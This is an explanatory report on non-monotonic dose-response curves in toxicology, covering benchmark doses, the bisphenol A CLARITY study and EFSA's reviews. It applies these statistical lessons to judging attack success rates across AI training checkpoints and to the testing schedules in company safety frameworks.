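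| Lower bound of benchmark dose | 8 | 9 |

With the benchmark dose, the laboratory gains something from using more rats, because a more precise estimate raises the lower bound.

The answer still depends on the choice of curve. If the exponent is bd^k instead of bd, the curve can start out flatter, and the benchmark dose is then about 17 mg/kg with a lower bound of about 6. The data are too sparse to show which version is right. More and colleagues therefore recommend model averaging. For yes-or-no outcomes, they fit eight curves, which normally start with equal weight, and then give more weight to those that fit the data better. Combining the curves gives a probability distribution for the benchmark dose, and the lower bound is the 5th percentile of that distribution.

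This Bayesian method can also use earlier evidence, such as how often untreated rats develop lesions. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) reports that the Bayesian results remained stable in one small study with a poor design, while intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, depended heavily on the number of resamples.

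Very poor data can make the lower bound too low to be useful. More and colleagues recommend considering an alternative if, for example, the benchmark dose is more than 20 times its lower bound. Assessors can then use the most likely benchmark dose or, as a last resort, the no-effect level. These alternatives can bring back the old leniency towards weak studies when the data are weakest.

### What a monotonic curve does to a reversal

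All the standard curves are monotonic. Suppose the four groups had 0, 8, 2 and 12 rats with lesions. No monotonic curve can follow the fall from 8 to 2. The closest fit puts both doses at 5 rats in 20, which turns the reversal into a flat stretch. The no-effect level is even more misleading. Taken literally, it is 30 mg/kg, because 2 rats in 20 is not significantly more than none, even though 8 in 20 had lesions at 10 mg/kg.

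To judge whether a data set is good enough to model, More and colleagues compare pairs of dose groups with one-sided tests, which detect differences only in the expected direction. They therefore assume a direction of effect before fitting a curve.

Researchers may also remove data points that don't fit the expected curve. Zhang, Holden-Wiltse and colleagues (2013) studied how well the HIV drug efavirenz suppresses different strains of the virus in the laboratory (*A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50*). Low concentrations made some resistant strains multiply faster, while high concentrations suppressed them. The usual S-shaped curve could not be fitted to three of the ten data sets. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers generally delete the observations that break the pattern, but doing so would have left only two observations in one of these data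 sets. They instead used a flexible curve that follows the local trend. Where the response was monotonic, the flexible curve gave results close to those of the S-shaped curve.

The guidance by More and colleagues contains the main replies to this criticism. It limits the method to monotonic responses and treats the curves as statistical tools for estimating one dose, not as descriptions of the underlying biology. It also includes a check that compares the best curve with a "full model", which matches the observed result in every group exactly. If no curve fits well, the guidance tells the analyst to plot the data and look for a non-monotonic pattern. This check would probably catch the example with 0, 8, 2 and 12 rats. Some reversals, like the one in the lasiocarpine study, have causes that make it reasonable to leave out the top dose.

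These replies work well for setting a threshold but are less useful for finding a reversal. A check of fit can miss a reversal if the study isn't sensitive enough. Even a difference of 8 rats in 20 versus 2 in 20 narrowly misses significance in a direct comparison (p = 0.065), and a shallower reversal could easily pass the check. Fitting a monotonic curve to robustness scores assumes there is no reversal, so an evaluator looking for one needs a test that lets the curve change direction.

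### Why toxicologists count litters

In studies of birth defects, laboratories give the substance to pregnant females and examine their pups. Suppose 20 treated and 20 untreated mothers have eight pups each, and 24 of the 160 pups from treated mothers have a defect, compared with 10 of the 160 from untreated mothers. If every pup counts as a separate observation, the difference is significant (p = 0.01).

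But pups in a litter share a womb, many of their genes and their mother's reaction to the dose, so they tend to be affected together. If the correlation between littermates is 0.3, the effective-sample formula used for repeated responses from OLMo 3 gives

160 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 52 pups per group

and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.15). Nothing about the pups has changed, only the amount of independent evidence that they provide.

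The simplest way to account for the correlation between littermates is to calculate the share of affected pups in each litter and compare litters. More and colleagues keep the individual pups in the analysis but estimate the correlation along with the dose-response curve. Ignoring the correlation makes the interval around the benchmark dose too narrow, so the lower bound is too high and the resulting limit too lenient.

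The litter is also the right unit because the researcher assigns the dose to the mother, just as a developer applies a training method to a whole run.

### "No significant loss of robustness"

A developer who reports "no significant loss of robustness" is using the logic of the no-effect level. Suppose attacks on a chatbot succeed in 10 of 50 attempts at one checkpoint and 17 of 50 at a later one. The attack success rate has risen from 20% to 34%, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the report would be accurate. With 500 attempts per checkpoint, the same percentages would be clearly significant, so a developer who runs fewer tests is more likely to report no significant loss.

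Schreiber and Goldstein's last checkpoints without significant misalignment are no-effect levels in all but name, so they have the same faults.

The benchmark dose suggests a better rule. Before testing, the evaluator chooses the smallest loss of robustness that would change a decision, as the margin. The upper confidence bound on the loss must then be below this margin for the developer to claim that robustness has held up. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the attack success rate rises from 20% to 22%. If the attempts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is about 15 points with 50 attempts per checkpoint, which is too high to support the claim, and about 4 points with 2,000, which is low enough.

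A margin does not correct for a weak attack, however, which is like a top dose that was too low. Evaluators can partly address this by running the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable, such as the one before safety training, and disregarding a reassuring result if the attack fails there too.

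## Bisphenol A: different readings of the same curves

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins that line some food cans. Small amounts migrate into food and drink, and researchers have found BPA or its breakdown products in human blood, urine and breast milk. BPA binds to the body's oestrogen receptors, so some toxicologists suspect that very small doses could do harm that larger doses don't. Others think the evidence for this is mostly noise. Both sides have studied rats from the same experiment and reached opposite conclusions.

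### How a hormone-like chemical could change direction

A hormone acts by binding to receptors, proteins that switch on a response in the cell. At low doses, more of a hormone-like chemical fills more receptors, so the response grows. Once most receptors are full, a higher dose adds little. But a strongly stimulated cell may protect itself by making fewer receptors, and the response then shrinks as the dose rises. *Human infertility* lists this down-regulation as one of several causes of non-monotonic curves, along with competition for receptors and negative feedback.

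A simple model shows how it works:

response = d / (K + d) × D / (D + d)

The first fraction is the share of receptors that dose d fills, and K is the dose that fills half of them. The second is the share of receptors that the cell keeps, and D is the dose at which it has lost half. One fraction rises and the other falls, so the response peaks at d = √(KD). With K = 1 and D = 100, it looks like this:

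| Dose | Response (% of maximum) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

A laboratory that tested only doses of 1 and 100 would get the same response twice and might report a plateau.

BPA also acts on more than one kind of receptor. At higher exposures it blocks receptors for male hormones and interacts with those for thyroid and stress hormones, according to the National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights* (2021). If two of these effects push a tissue in opposite directions, their sum can change direction even though each effect is monotonic. *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals* describes a computer model in which an outside chemical acting alongside a natural hormone produced a non-monotonic response in gene activity.

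All of this makes a reversal plausible, but it doesn't show whether BPA causes one in a living animal, at what dose, or whether the animal is worse off.

### The argument over low doses

In a 2012 review, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues argued that when a curve changes direction, tests at high doses cannot predict the effects of low ones. Regulators usually start with high doses and work down until the effects disappear. If the review is right, that procedure could produce unsafe limits for hormone-like chemicals.

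*A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* describes a study of DEHP, a chemical that makes plastic flexible. A high dose increased the activity of an oestrogen-making enzyme in the brains of newborn male rats. A dose 100 times lower seemed to have no effect, and a conventional study would have stopped there. The researchers tested even lower doses and found that one 37 times below the seemingly ineffective dose significantly reduced the enzyme's activity.

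Lorenz Rhomberg and Julie Goodman replied the same year, arguing that Vandenberg and colleagues had chosen their evidence selectively and that much of it had not been replicated. The objection is serious because noise alone makes almost any flat curve with five or six dose groups look non-monotonic. A reviewer who searches hundreds of studies for reversals will find plenty, even if none are real. It would be more useful to know how often a reversal reappears when someone repeats the experiment with new animals.

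*Toxicology*, a 2015 position paper from the German Society of Toxicology, reports that many scientists think ordinary thresholds apply to hormone-like chemicals. They point to diethylstilbestrol, a potent and well-studied synthetic oestrogen whose harmful effects in animals and people depend on dose in the usual way. Evidence from this one drug can't rule out a reversal in a chemical that acts on a different set of receptors.

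US officials also disagreed. Birnbaum (2012), writing in *Environmental Chemicals* as director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, said that studies of human populations suggested low doses of such chemicals may be unsafe. Two years later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the low-dose studies of BPA were too inconsistent to support a coherent account of its effects.

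### One experiment for both sides

The two agencies had by then started a joint experiment, CLARITY-BPA, under the National Toxicology Program. FDA scientists ran a "core" study that followed the standard rules for regulatory tests. Fourteen university laboratories tested siblings of the core study's rats, or tissue from those siblings, for effects that regulatory studies don't usually measure, such as changes in gene activity or in the fine structure of an organ. Both groups used rats from the same colony, housed and dosed in the same way, so neither could attribute a disagreement to differences between the animals.

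The rats received 0, 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 micrograms (μg) of BPA per kg of body weight each day. Dosing began in the womb, through the mother, and continued by tube into each pup's stomach. It ended at 21 days of age in the "stop-dose" arm and went on for up to two years in the "continuous-dose" arm. Other groups received ethinyl estradiol, the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, to check that these rats responded to an oestrogen. The higher dose of ethinyl estradiol clearly affected the females.

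The core study had 46 to 50 animals of each sex in every control and BPA group for the two-year results, and 20 to 26 for the one-year results. The university groups were often much smaller, with around ten animals each. Staff assigned animals at random, used only one pup of each sex per litter for any given measurement, and concealed each sample's treatment group during analysis.

Tenfold steps let five dose groups cover a 10,000-fold range, but they are much wider than the two- to fourfold steps the OECD recommends. The lowest dose is also above the World Health Organization's estimate of intake for heavily exposed adults, which is at most about 1.5 μg per kg a day.

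The control group may not have been free of BPA either. In an earlier 90-day study at the same centre, control rats had about as much of a BPA breakdown product in their blood as rats given 2.5 μg. Nobody found the source, and the CLARITY team assumed it could have happened again. If it did, comparing the controls with the lowest-dose group would reveal little about BPA.

### The same tumours, two explanations

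The core study found an excess of one type of breast cancer, adenocarcinoma, in females from the stop-dose arm. These are the rates after two years, adjusted for rats that died early:

| Daily dose (μg/kg) | Rats with adenocarcinoma |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 2.5 | 33% |
| 25 | 16% |
| 250 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 25% |
| 25,000 | 16% |

Only the lowest dose group differed significantly from the controls. The FDA scientists thought BPA was unlikely to be the cause, since the excess of tumours appeared at only one dose and in only one arm of the study. Overall, they concluded that their data did not suggest a plausible hazard at the lower doses. The university team that studied the same organ cited the same tumours to support its finding that low doses had larger effects.

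The FDA scientists' first argument partly assumes what is in dispute, because the lack of a steady increase is evidence against a BPA effect only if that effect should grow with dose. Their second argument is better. Rats in the continuous-dose arm had the same early exposure and then much more, yet they showed no significant excess. Anyone who attributes the excess to BPA has to explain why further doses would protect the rats.

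There are also statistical reasons for caution. The study didn't correct its tumour results for the number of comparisons, and the published p-value for the lowest dose (between 0.01 and 0.05) would not be significant after a simple correction for five doses. The controls also had the lowest tumour rate of the six groups, which would happen by chance one time in six. If their rate was low by chance, every dose would look worse than it was, and the scientists had few records of how often untreated rats of this strain develop such tumours.

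The university laboratories didn't all agree with Vandenberg and colleagues. Those studying the ovary, uterus, prostate and urethra reported effects at low doses, and some of these effects were weaker or absent at high doses. The laboratory that studied the testis found little or no effect. Another found that 45 of 1,160 immune measurements differed from the controls, mostly without a pattern, and concluded that BPA was unlikely to impair immunity in adult rats.

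### A break between 25 and 250

The university team that studied the mammary gland made the most detailed case for a reversal. In *A combined morphometric and statistical approach to assess non-monotonicity*, Montévil and colleagues (2020) examined glands from female rats aged 21 days, 90 days and six months, with eight to ten rats per group at each age. For the youngest rats, they used a microscope and custom software to image each gland in three dimensions and measure 91 features of its branching ducts, such as their thickness and how sharply they turned.

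No single feature gave a significant result in their analysis. Their case rests on a pattern across many features, in which glands from the 25 μg group differed from those in the 250 μg group more than any other neighbouring pair. They described the pattern with a straight line plus a step:

y = a + bx + c × s(x)

Here y is the feature, x is the dose, and s(x) is 0 below the break and 1 above it. If b is positive and c is negative, the curve rises, drops suddenly at the break, and then rises again. The model assumes the same slope on both sides and an instant change at the break. The data include no dose between 25 and 250 μg, so they can't show whether the change is sudden.

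The position of the break is the weak point of such a model. Six dose groups have five gaps between them, and one of them will always contain the largest change. If each gap had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, an analyst who picked the gap with the largest change would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding a "significant" break in pure noise. Montévil and colleagues put the break between 250 and 2,500 μg instead for one of their published features, how elongated the gland was.

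They handled this problem sensibly. They used the 21-day-old rats only to form the hypothesis that the largest changes cluster between 25 and 250 μg. They then tested it on four other sets of rats, from both dosing arms and both older ages, using a permutation test. This test shuffles the dose labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a cluster as strong as the real one. The cluster appeared again and was unlikely to be due to chance.

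An evaluator who notices a drop between two checkpoints can do the same by naming the interval in advance and testing for a drop there in a run with another seed.

The argument has two gaps. First, the four sets contained different rats, but sisters from one litter could appear in several sets, and all the rats shared one dosing programme. An accident that affected the whole 25 μg group could therefore show up in every set. Second, the test measured where the largest change occurred, not its direction. A feature that stayed level up to 25 μg, dropped, and then stayed level again would support the hypothesis even though its curve is monotonic. The permutation test is therefore better evidence that BPA affected these glands than that its effect reversed.

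The team scored glands from the earlier 90-day study too, and these give some support. In rats aged 90 days, the development score dropped between 25 and 260 μg, close to the same interval. They also found a difference between the controls and the 2.5 μg group in that study, which is odd because those two groups had similar amounts of BPA in their blood.

Campaigners claimed more than the data support. In *Health groups call on the European Parliament to protect children’s health*, the Health and Environment Alliance said that the study demonstrated a causal relationship. The Food Packaging Forum quoted the view that a non-monotonic curve needs no biological explanation if the statistics are rigorous enough, which would require very strong statistical evidence.

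### EFSA's reanalysis

Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, reanalysed the study for EFSA. They objected that step functions are used in engineering, where a voltage can change instantly, but are not common or conventional in biology. They took nine outcomes from the published figures and tested them with more usual methods.

They began with an F-test, which asks whether the groups differ at all and makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It compares the variation between groups with the variation among rats in the same group. For uneven duct thickness, the total variation was 2,098 units, of which 420 lay between the six groups. With 59 rats,

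F = (420 / 5) / ((2,098 − 420) / 53) ≈ 2.65

which gives p = 0.033. This was the only significant result of the nine, and it came mainly from high values in the 25 μg group. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time.

However, because the F-test allows for every possible pattern, it is less sensitive to any particular one. A model with a line and a step is more powerful, but only if the analyst chooses the break before seeing the data. For elongation of the gland, the F-test gave p = 0.095, with 2.36 units of variation between groups out of 14.92. If a line and a step, with the break fixed in advance, accounted for 2.0 of those 2.36 units, the p-value would be 0.018. If the analyst had instead tried all five gaps and kept the best, a p-value that accounts for this search could be as high as 0.09, which would remove the advantage over the F-test.

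Lambré and colleagues then fitted four families of standard dose-response curves to the duct thickness data, and none did significantly better than a flat line. Every formula they list can only rise or only fall, although they describe the curves as flexible enough to capture non-monotonicity. We would expect a poor fit if the response really reversed, but also if one group had unusual values by chance, so we can't use this part of the reanalysis to tell the two apart.

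Finally, they tried splines, which are smooth curves that can change direction, made of pieces joined at points called knots. The result was not significant with three knots (p = 0.48) but was with four (p = 0.03). They dismissed the second result as overfitting, meaning the curve followed noise. That may be right, but the four-knot curve had only three adjustable shape parameters for six groups, so it was less flexible than the F-test. A simpler reason for doubt is that this was their second attempt, and correcting for two attempts would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

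They judged the evidence for a reversal "weak and inconclusive", which seems fair for the individual outcomes. But they tested those outcomes one at a time, while Montévil and colleagues' main claim was that many features changed in the same place. They also criticised the step function because it was built around the dose that stood out. That is a good objection to the curves fitted to the 21-day-old rats, but not to the test on the other four sets. A new experiment with several doses between 25 and 250 μg would do more to settle the question than another analysis of these rats.

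### The 2023 limit

In the same assessment, EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kg of body weight, a factor of 20,000. Average dietary exposure in every age group was roughly 100 to 1,000 times the new limit, so EFSA concluded that BPA in food was a health concern.

The old limit was based on changes in kidney weight in mice. The new one came from a study of mice exposed to BPA during development, which had a higher share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation and autoimmune disease. EFSA calculated a benchmark dose for a 40% increase in these cells and took its lower bound, about 530 nanograms per kg. People clear BPA from the blood differently from mice, so EFSA multiplied this by 0.0155 to get an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms. It then divided by 50 to allow for uncertainty:

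8.2 / 50 ≈ 0.16, rounded to 0.2 nanograms per kg per day

The uncertainty factor of 50 includes an extra factor of two because EFSA thought it more likely than not that some other harmful effect begins at an even lower dose.

EFSA's experts disagreed about the Th17 cells. Some doubted the result because the study had measured many things, so the increase might be due to chance, because it might be temporary, and because having more Th17 cells is not itself a disease. Others took it seriously because the cells had roughly doubled, other studies had found related effects, and the exposure came at a sensitive time for the developing immune system. The conversion from mice to people was also uncertain, since the true factor could be up to ten times the value used.

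The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment raised similar objections, questioning whether a change in these cells was enough to show harm to people. The German institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms per kg, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. At the high end of the range, the consultancy Exponent describes a paper that puts the no-effect level in the CLARITY core study at 25,000 μg per kg, the highest dose tested. The trade association Plastics Europe had earlier sent EFSA an Exponent analysis of the study's draft results.

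EFSA derived its benchmark dose from an increase in Th17 cells, and would have cut the limit to the same level if every BPA curve only rose. Vandenberg and colleagues had made two claims that people often treat as one: that hormone-like chemicals can act at very low doses, and that their effects can be non-monotonic, changing direction as the dose rises. EFSA accepted the first claim for BPA because of the mouse study, but its limit did not depend on the second.

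## The European review of 179 animal data sets

Bisphenol A is only one chemical. Regulators also wanted to know whether reversals are common enough to change how they test chemicals in general.

In 2013, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a draft review covering chemicals that interfere with oestrogens, male hormones or thyroid hormones. The agency concluded that reversals do occur, but that its existing tests were unlikely to miss harmful effects because of them. A year later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found that the EPA had not consistently applied clear rules for finding studies, selecting them and judging their quality. The committee therefore thought the evidence did not adequately support the draft's conclusions.

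EFSA's review did set such rules. Beausoleil and colleagues, from four institutions in France, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands, carried it out and published it in 2016.

### From 10,000 studies to 179 data sets

The literature search returned some 10,000 studies, according to EFSA's *Update on non-monotonic dose response*. The reviewers left out hormones, pharmaceuticals and essential nutrients. They then kept the studies that met their standards of relevance and reliability and contained signs of a reversal. This left 49 animal studies with 202 data sets, each recording one outcome across a range of doses. Limitations in the data ruled out 23 of these, so the reviewers analysed 179 data sets from 42 studies. They could analyse only 13 of the 311 data sets from cells and tissues, and none of the nine from humans.

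Every data set had at least five dose groups and a control. Fewer doses cannot provide evidence of a reversal, according to the journal version of the review, *Evaluating the evidence for non-monotonic dose-response relationships* (Varret, Beronius and colleagues, 2018). A standard 90-day rat study with three doses would therefore not have qualified.

### Six questions about each curve

Two experts reviewed each data set using six questions, and each "no" counted in favour of a reversal. In their 2021 opinion for EFSA, More and colleagues list the questions, which amount to the following:

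1. Could the pattern be random variation around a flat line? If so, the substance may have no effect at all.
2. Could it be random variation around a monotonic curve?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it? An error in preparing one dose, for example, would affect every animal in that group.
4. Is the change in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve steeper than is biologically realistic? A sudden jump between doses may point to an error.
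6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions? A curve that zigzags looks more like noise than like a simple rise and fall.

The reviewers used significance tests for the first two criteria and plots of the data with confidence intervals for the other four. Ten data sets (6%) met all six criteria and 36 (20%) met five. The reviewers concluded that in most of the 179 data sets, one outlying dose group had probably caused the apparent reversal.

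The Endocrine Society (2021), a professional body for hormone researchers and doctors, objected to several of the criteria. It considered visual inspection inadequate when so few data sets passed, and asked how anyone could judge steepness objectively. It also called the 5% cut-off arbitrary, because a change of 1% to 3% in receptor binding can have profound effects.

The Society also argued that five groups should be enough if one of them is the control. A short calculation supports this. Suppose a response rises once and then falls once. To rule out a single misleading group as the cause, the reversal must remain after any one group is removed. This is impossible with four groups, because the third response would have to be higher than the second for the reversal to remain without the first group, and lower than the second for it to remain without the last. Five groups can pass this test,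 for example with responses of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. If an evaluator has only four checkpoints, a single misleading one could therefore always explain a simple rise and fall.

The outlier criterion can also reject a real reversal. In one mouse study, caffeine increased movement at every dose except the highest. The data set failed only this criterion, because the reversal depended on a single dose group. But the reversal is plausible, since caffeine stimulates movement by blocking a particular receptor and also acts on other targets at high doses. Two more studies, one in mice and one in rats, found the same rise and fall and failed the same criterion. An outlier in one study is a good reason for doubt, but judging each data set separately overlooks how unlikely errors are to produce the same pattern in three.

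### Why 6% is not the prevalence of reversals

The 6% is the share of selected data sets that passed these criteria. The share of all dose-response curves that truly reverse could be much higher or lower.

Choosing studies with signs of a reversal makes reversals look more common than they are. But the review also excluded hormones and pharmaceuticals, which removed many of the substances most likely to cause reversals. The search also depended on the words that papers used. One bisphenol A study qualified because its authors had looked for a reversal, although they found none. The search could miss studies that found a reversal but didn't use the word "non-monotonic".

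The data sets aren't independent either. Of those that the reviewers collected, 70 were on bisphenol A, DEHP or another plastic softener, and only one of the 70 met all six criteria. At least four of the ten data sets that met all six came from a single experiment, which measured several liver markers in rats given the insecticide by-product alpha-HCH. At least 5 of the 42 studies (12%) produced a data set that met all six.

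Even for these data sets, the pass rate depends on how often the criteria give the wrong answer:

share that pass = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Here t is the share of data sets with a true reversal, s is the chance that a true reversal passes, and f is the chance that a false one passes. If s is 30% and f is 1%, a pass rate of 10 in 179 implies that about 16% of the data sets contain a true reversal. If s is 80% and f is 5%, the implied share is less than 1%. Nobody has measured s or f for the six criteria, though researchers could estimate both by applying the criteria to simulated data.

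Varret and colleagues describe the ten data sets only as possible evidence that still needs replication. The 2016 report concluded that the evidence so far did not support the idea that reversals are common among substances relevant to food safety.

### From pass or fail to a probability

In 2017 Chevillotte and colleagues reanalysed the review's data with a method that gives a probability of non-monotonicity instead of a count of criteria. Published studies often report only the average, the spread and the number of animals for each dose group, so the method uses these summaries to generate animals at random, producing 10,000 simulated curves for each real one. It then tests whether the differences between doses in each simulated curve are statistically significant, and classifies the curve as flat, rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted-U-shaped or more complex. The probability is the share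 of simulated curves that change direction.

Two data sets that failed only the outlier criterion had very different results. The probability of a reversal was 100% for the effect of the solvent acetonitrile on a brain enzyme in mice. A monotonic curve was more likely, at 56%, for the effect of the disinfectant triclosan on a thyroid hormone in rats.

The probability is easy to misread, though. The simulations start from the observed averages, so they treat any noise in those averages as part of the true response. Suppose two groups differ by exactly 1.96 standard errors, just enough for significance at the 5% level. Half of the simulated differences will be larger and half smaller, so a result that is barely significant gets a probability of 50%. For a single difference of z standard errors,

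probability = Φ(z − 1.96)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A probability of 78% corresponds to z = 2.73, or a p-value of about 0.006. A reversal needs at least two such differences, one in each direction.

The method therefore estimates how often a repeat of the experiment would show a significant reversal if the true averages were exactly those observed. Real repeats would probably show one less often, because the reviewers selected data sets that already seemed to reverse, and chance will have exaggerated some of those patterns. The simulations also cannot reveal an accident that affected a whole dose group, because every simulation of that group includes the accident's effect.

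How the random numbers are drawn also matters, and More and colleagues report results from two versions of the method. Monte Carlo sampling draws each value independently. Latin hypercube sampling divides the distribution into equally probable slices and draws from each, which keeps the simulated averages closer to the observed ones.

| Outcome | Shape | Monte Carlo | Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
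| Heart rate two hours after a dose of tropane alkaloids (plant toxins) | U | 66.1% | 99.98% |
| | Steady rise | 33.8% | 0.02% |
| Weight of newborn rats exposed to bisphenol A | Inverted U | 58.8% | 45.9% |
| | Steady rise | 25.1% | 53.7% |

The sampling method changes which shape is more likely for the newborn rats. Independent draws more closely match how a laboratory selects new animals, so the Monte Carlo figures are easier to interpret.

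Chevillotte and colleagues later added four checks on how robust the result is, including whether the highest or lowest point is real. They advised using the method only after someone has judged whether a reversal is biologically plausible, and they set no threshold for a convincing probability. More and colleagues found that the probabilities and the six criteria usually agreed where biologists could explain the reversal, but agreed less consistently elsewhere. In two data sets on precancerous changes in rat liver, five criteria were met and the probability was about 77%, yet the experts saw no sign of a reversal. They concluded that there is no gold standard for this kind of analysis.

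### EFSA's procedure for an apparent reversal

The 2021 opinion also advises EFSA's scientists on what to do when a curve seems to change direction:

| Where the curve reverses | What the study measured | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| At high doses | Any effect | Set the safety limit in the usual way |
| At low doses | Harm to the animal itself | Look for support from other experiments, and investigate further if there is none |
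| At low doses | An earlier biological change, such as a hormone level | Find out whether the change leads to harm, ideally by tracing each step |

A reversal at high doses rarely matters for a safety limit, because the limit depends on the lowest dose that causes harm.

A safety limit can account for an effect that reverses at low doses. Tropane alkaloids, for example, slow the heart at lower doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA based its limit on the no-effect level for the slowing, which also protects people from the faster heart rate.

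DEHP is harder to assess. Exposure after birth seems to change testosterone levels in a non-monotonic way, and several mechanisms could explain this. But a testosterone level is an intermediate measure, so More and colleagues recommended further work on its importance for DEHP's safety limit.

When biology or earlier results suggest a reversal, new experiments should include enough closely spaced low doses to detect it. Cell studies can test many more doses than animal studies and may help explain the mechanism, reducing the need for further animal testing.

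An evaluator of AI models would have to change the first step. Toxicologists concentrate on low doses because most people encounter those. Users encounter the checkpoint the developer releases, which is often a late one, so a decline near the end of training usually matters most. The distinction between harm and the changes that precede it is easier to apply. For example, OLMo 3's evaluation awareness fell and then rose. This is a reversal in an intermediate measure, so its importance depends on how much awareness changes the model's behavior.

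### Does a reversal need an explanation?

EFSA consulted the public on a draft of the opinion from December 2020 to February 2021. The Food Packaging Forum (2021), a charity concerned with chemicals in food packaging, objected that the draft required scientists to know the mechanism behind a reversal before accepting it. Toxicologists don't usually require this for a monotonic response. The Forum quoted the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1965 that biological plausibility depends on "the biological knowledge of the day". Regulators who accept only reversals they can explain may reject evidence of something new.

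The Endocrine Society agreed and added that judgements of plausibility should draw on endocrinology, where researchers have described at least seven mechanisms for reversals. It accused EFSA of treating a reversal as implausible whenever its detailed mechanism was unknown.

After receiving comments from 25 parties, EFSA replaced "biological plausibility" with "impact" in the title and changed the draft's statement that there were no indications of a reversal for bisphenol A to "no clear indications". But the final opinion kept the main requirement. For an effect that is harmful in itself, scientists still need to understand the mechanism to judge whether a reversal is plausible and what it means for the safety limit. EFSA's scientific committee adopted the opinion unanimously, according to EFSA's *105th plenary meeting scientific committee minutes* (2021).

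The opinion's justification is that statistics often can't settle whether a curve is non-monotonic. Monotonic and non-monotonic curves may fit the same data about equally well, and a single dose group may produce the whole pattern. This is a good reason to consider mechanisms when there is only one small study, but a weaker reason to require a mechanism after several independent experiments have found the same reversal.

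Experience with adversarial training supports the critics on this point. Researchers still disagree about why catastrophic overfitting happens, but they can produce it repeatedly and confirm it with strong attacks, so it would be a mistake to reject it for lack of an agreed mechanism. For safety training in general, where researchers know much less about mechanisms than toxicologists do, a second run with a different seed will often be more useful than a plausible explanation of the first.

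### The six criteria applied to a training run

Suppose an evaluator tests the phishing chatbot before safety training and at five checkpoints, making 500 independent attempts each time:

| Step | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 140 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 90 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 135 | 27% |
| 4,000 | 95 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 85 | 17% |

A flat line doesn't fit these results, since the rate falls by more than half. That only shows that training had an effect, so the comparison with a monotonic curve matters more. The rise from 18% to 27% is 3.4 standard errors. If the true rate were the same at both checkpoints, a rise that large would occur about once in 3,000 tries. It could have appeared in any of five neighbouring pairs, which raises the chance to roughly once in 600.

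This calculation includes only the noise from a limited number of attempts. If checkpoint noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference grows from 2.6 to 3.9 points. The chance of a rise this large somewhere in the series is then about 1 in 20. Chevillotte and colleagues' method would have the same weakness if the evaluator resampled only the attempts. The rise would be significant in about 93% of simulations, but in only 64% with checkpoint noise included. Both statistical criteria can therefore be used for checkpoints, provided the evaluator measures and includes checkpoint noise.

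The series fails the outlier criterion because removing either of two checkpoints eliminates all or most of the rise. Without step 3,000, the only remaining rise is one percentage point, from 18% to 19%. Without step 2,000, the rate falls throughout. The evaluator can test stored checkpoints from steps 2,250 and 2,750. If they score 19% and 26%, a nearby checkpoint supports each of the two original results, and no single checkpoint explains the reversal. This criterion is most useful as a reason to test more checkpoints.

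The evaluator should replace the 5% criterion with the margin, because 5% applied as a relative change would count a move from 18% to 19% as large enough. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the observed rise of 9 points and the later fall of 8 are both large enough, although the true changes could be smaller.

The steepness criterion doesn't apply to safety training, because nobody knows how quickly robustness can change during it. Image classifiers have lost most of their robustness within 100 batches. Evaluators who dismissed sudden changes as unrealistic would miss the most serious collapses.

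The requirement of exactly two directions doesn't apply to safety training either. This attack success rate falls, rises and falls again, as it would if training worked before and after a temporary loss of robustness. Counting changes of direction can still help to identify noise, which produces many of them.

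## Testing intervals in company safety frameworks and the EU code of practice

An evaluator can apply these criteria only to checkpoints that the developer has saved and shared. The largest AI companies mostly set their own rules on when to test, in safety frameworks, which are published policies for limiting catastrophic risks such as AI models helping people make biological weapons. The European Union also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a safety and security chapter for the most capable models.

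### The rules in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses but lets the company decide when to run the underlying tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing for dangerous capabilities "before we deploy our models and during development". In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's Astra model. The company's other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how it complies with the EU code and Californian law, and provides for "lighter-touch" tests between full risk assessments.

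| Trigger | Company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months since the last Risk Report | Anthropic | Publishes a new one |
| Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed | Anthropic | Publishes an analysis of that model |
| Finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Anthropic | Publishes an analysis within 30 days |
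| Development and planned deployment | OpenAI | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Release of an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed | OpenAI | May run a lighter test |
| Every six months | OpenAI | Decides whether to update its EU report on its most capable models |

The EU code also asks its signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues note. Google DeepMind's framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves their timing to the company.

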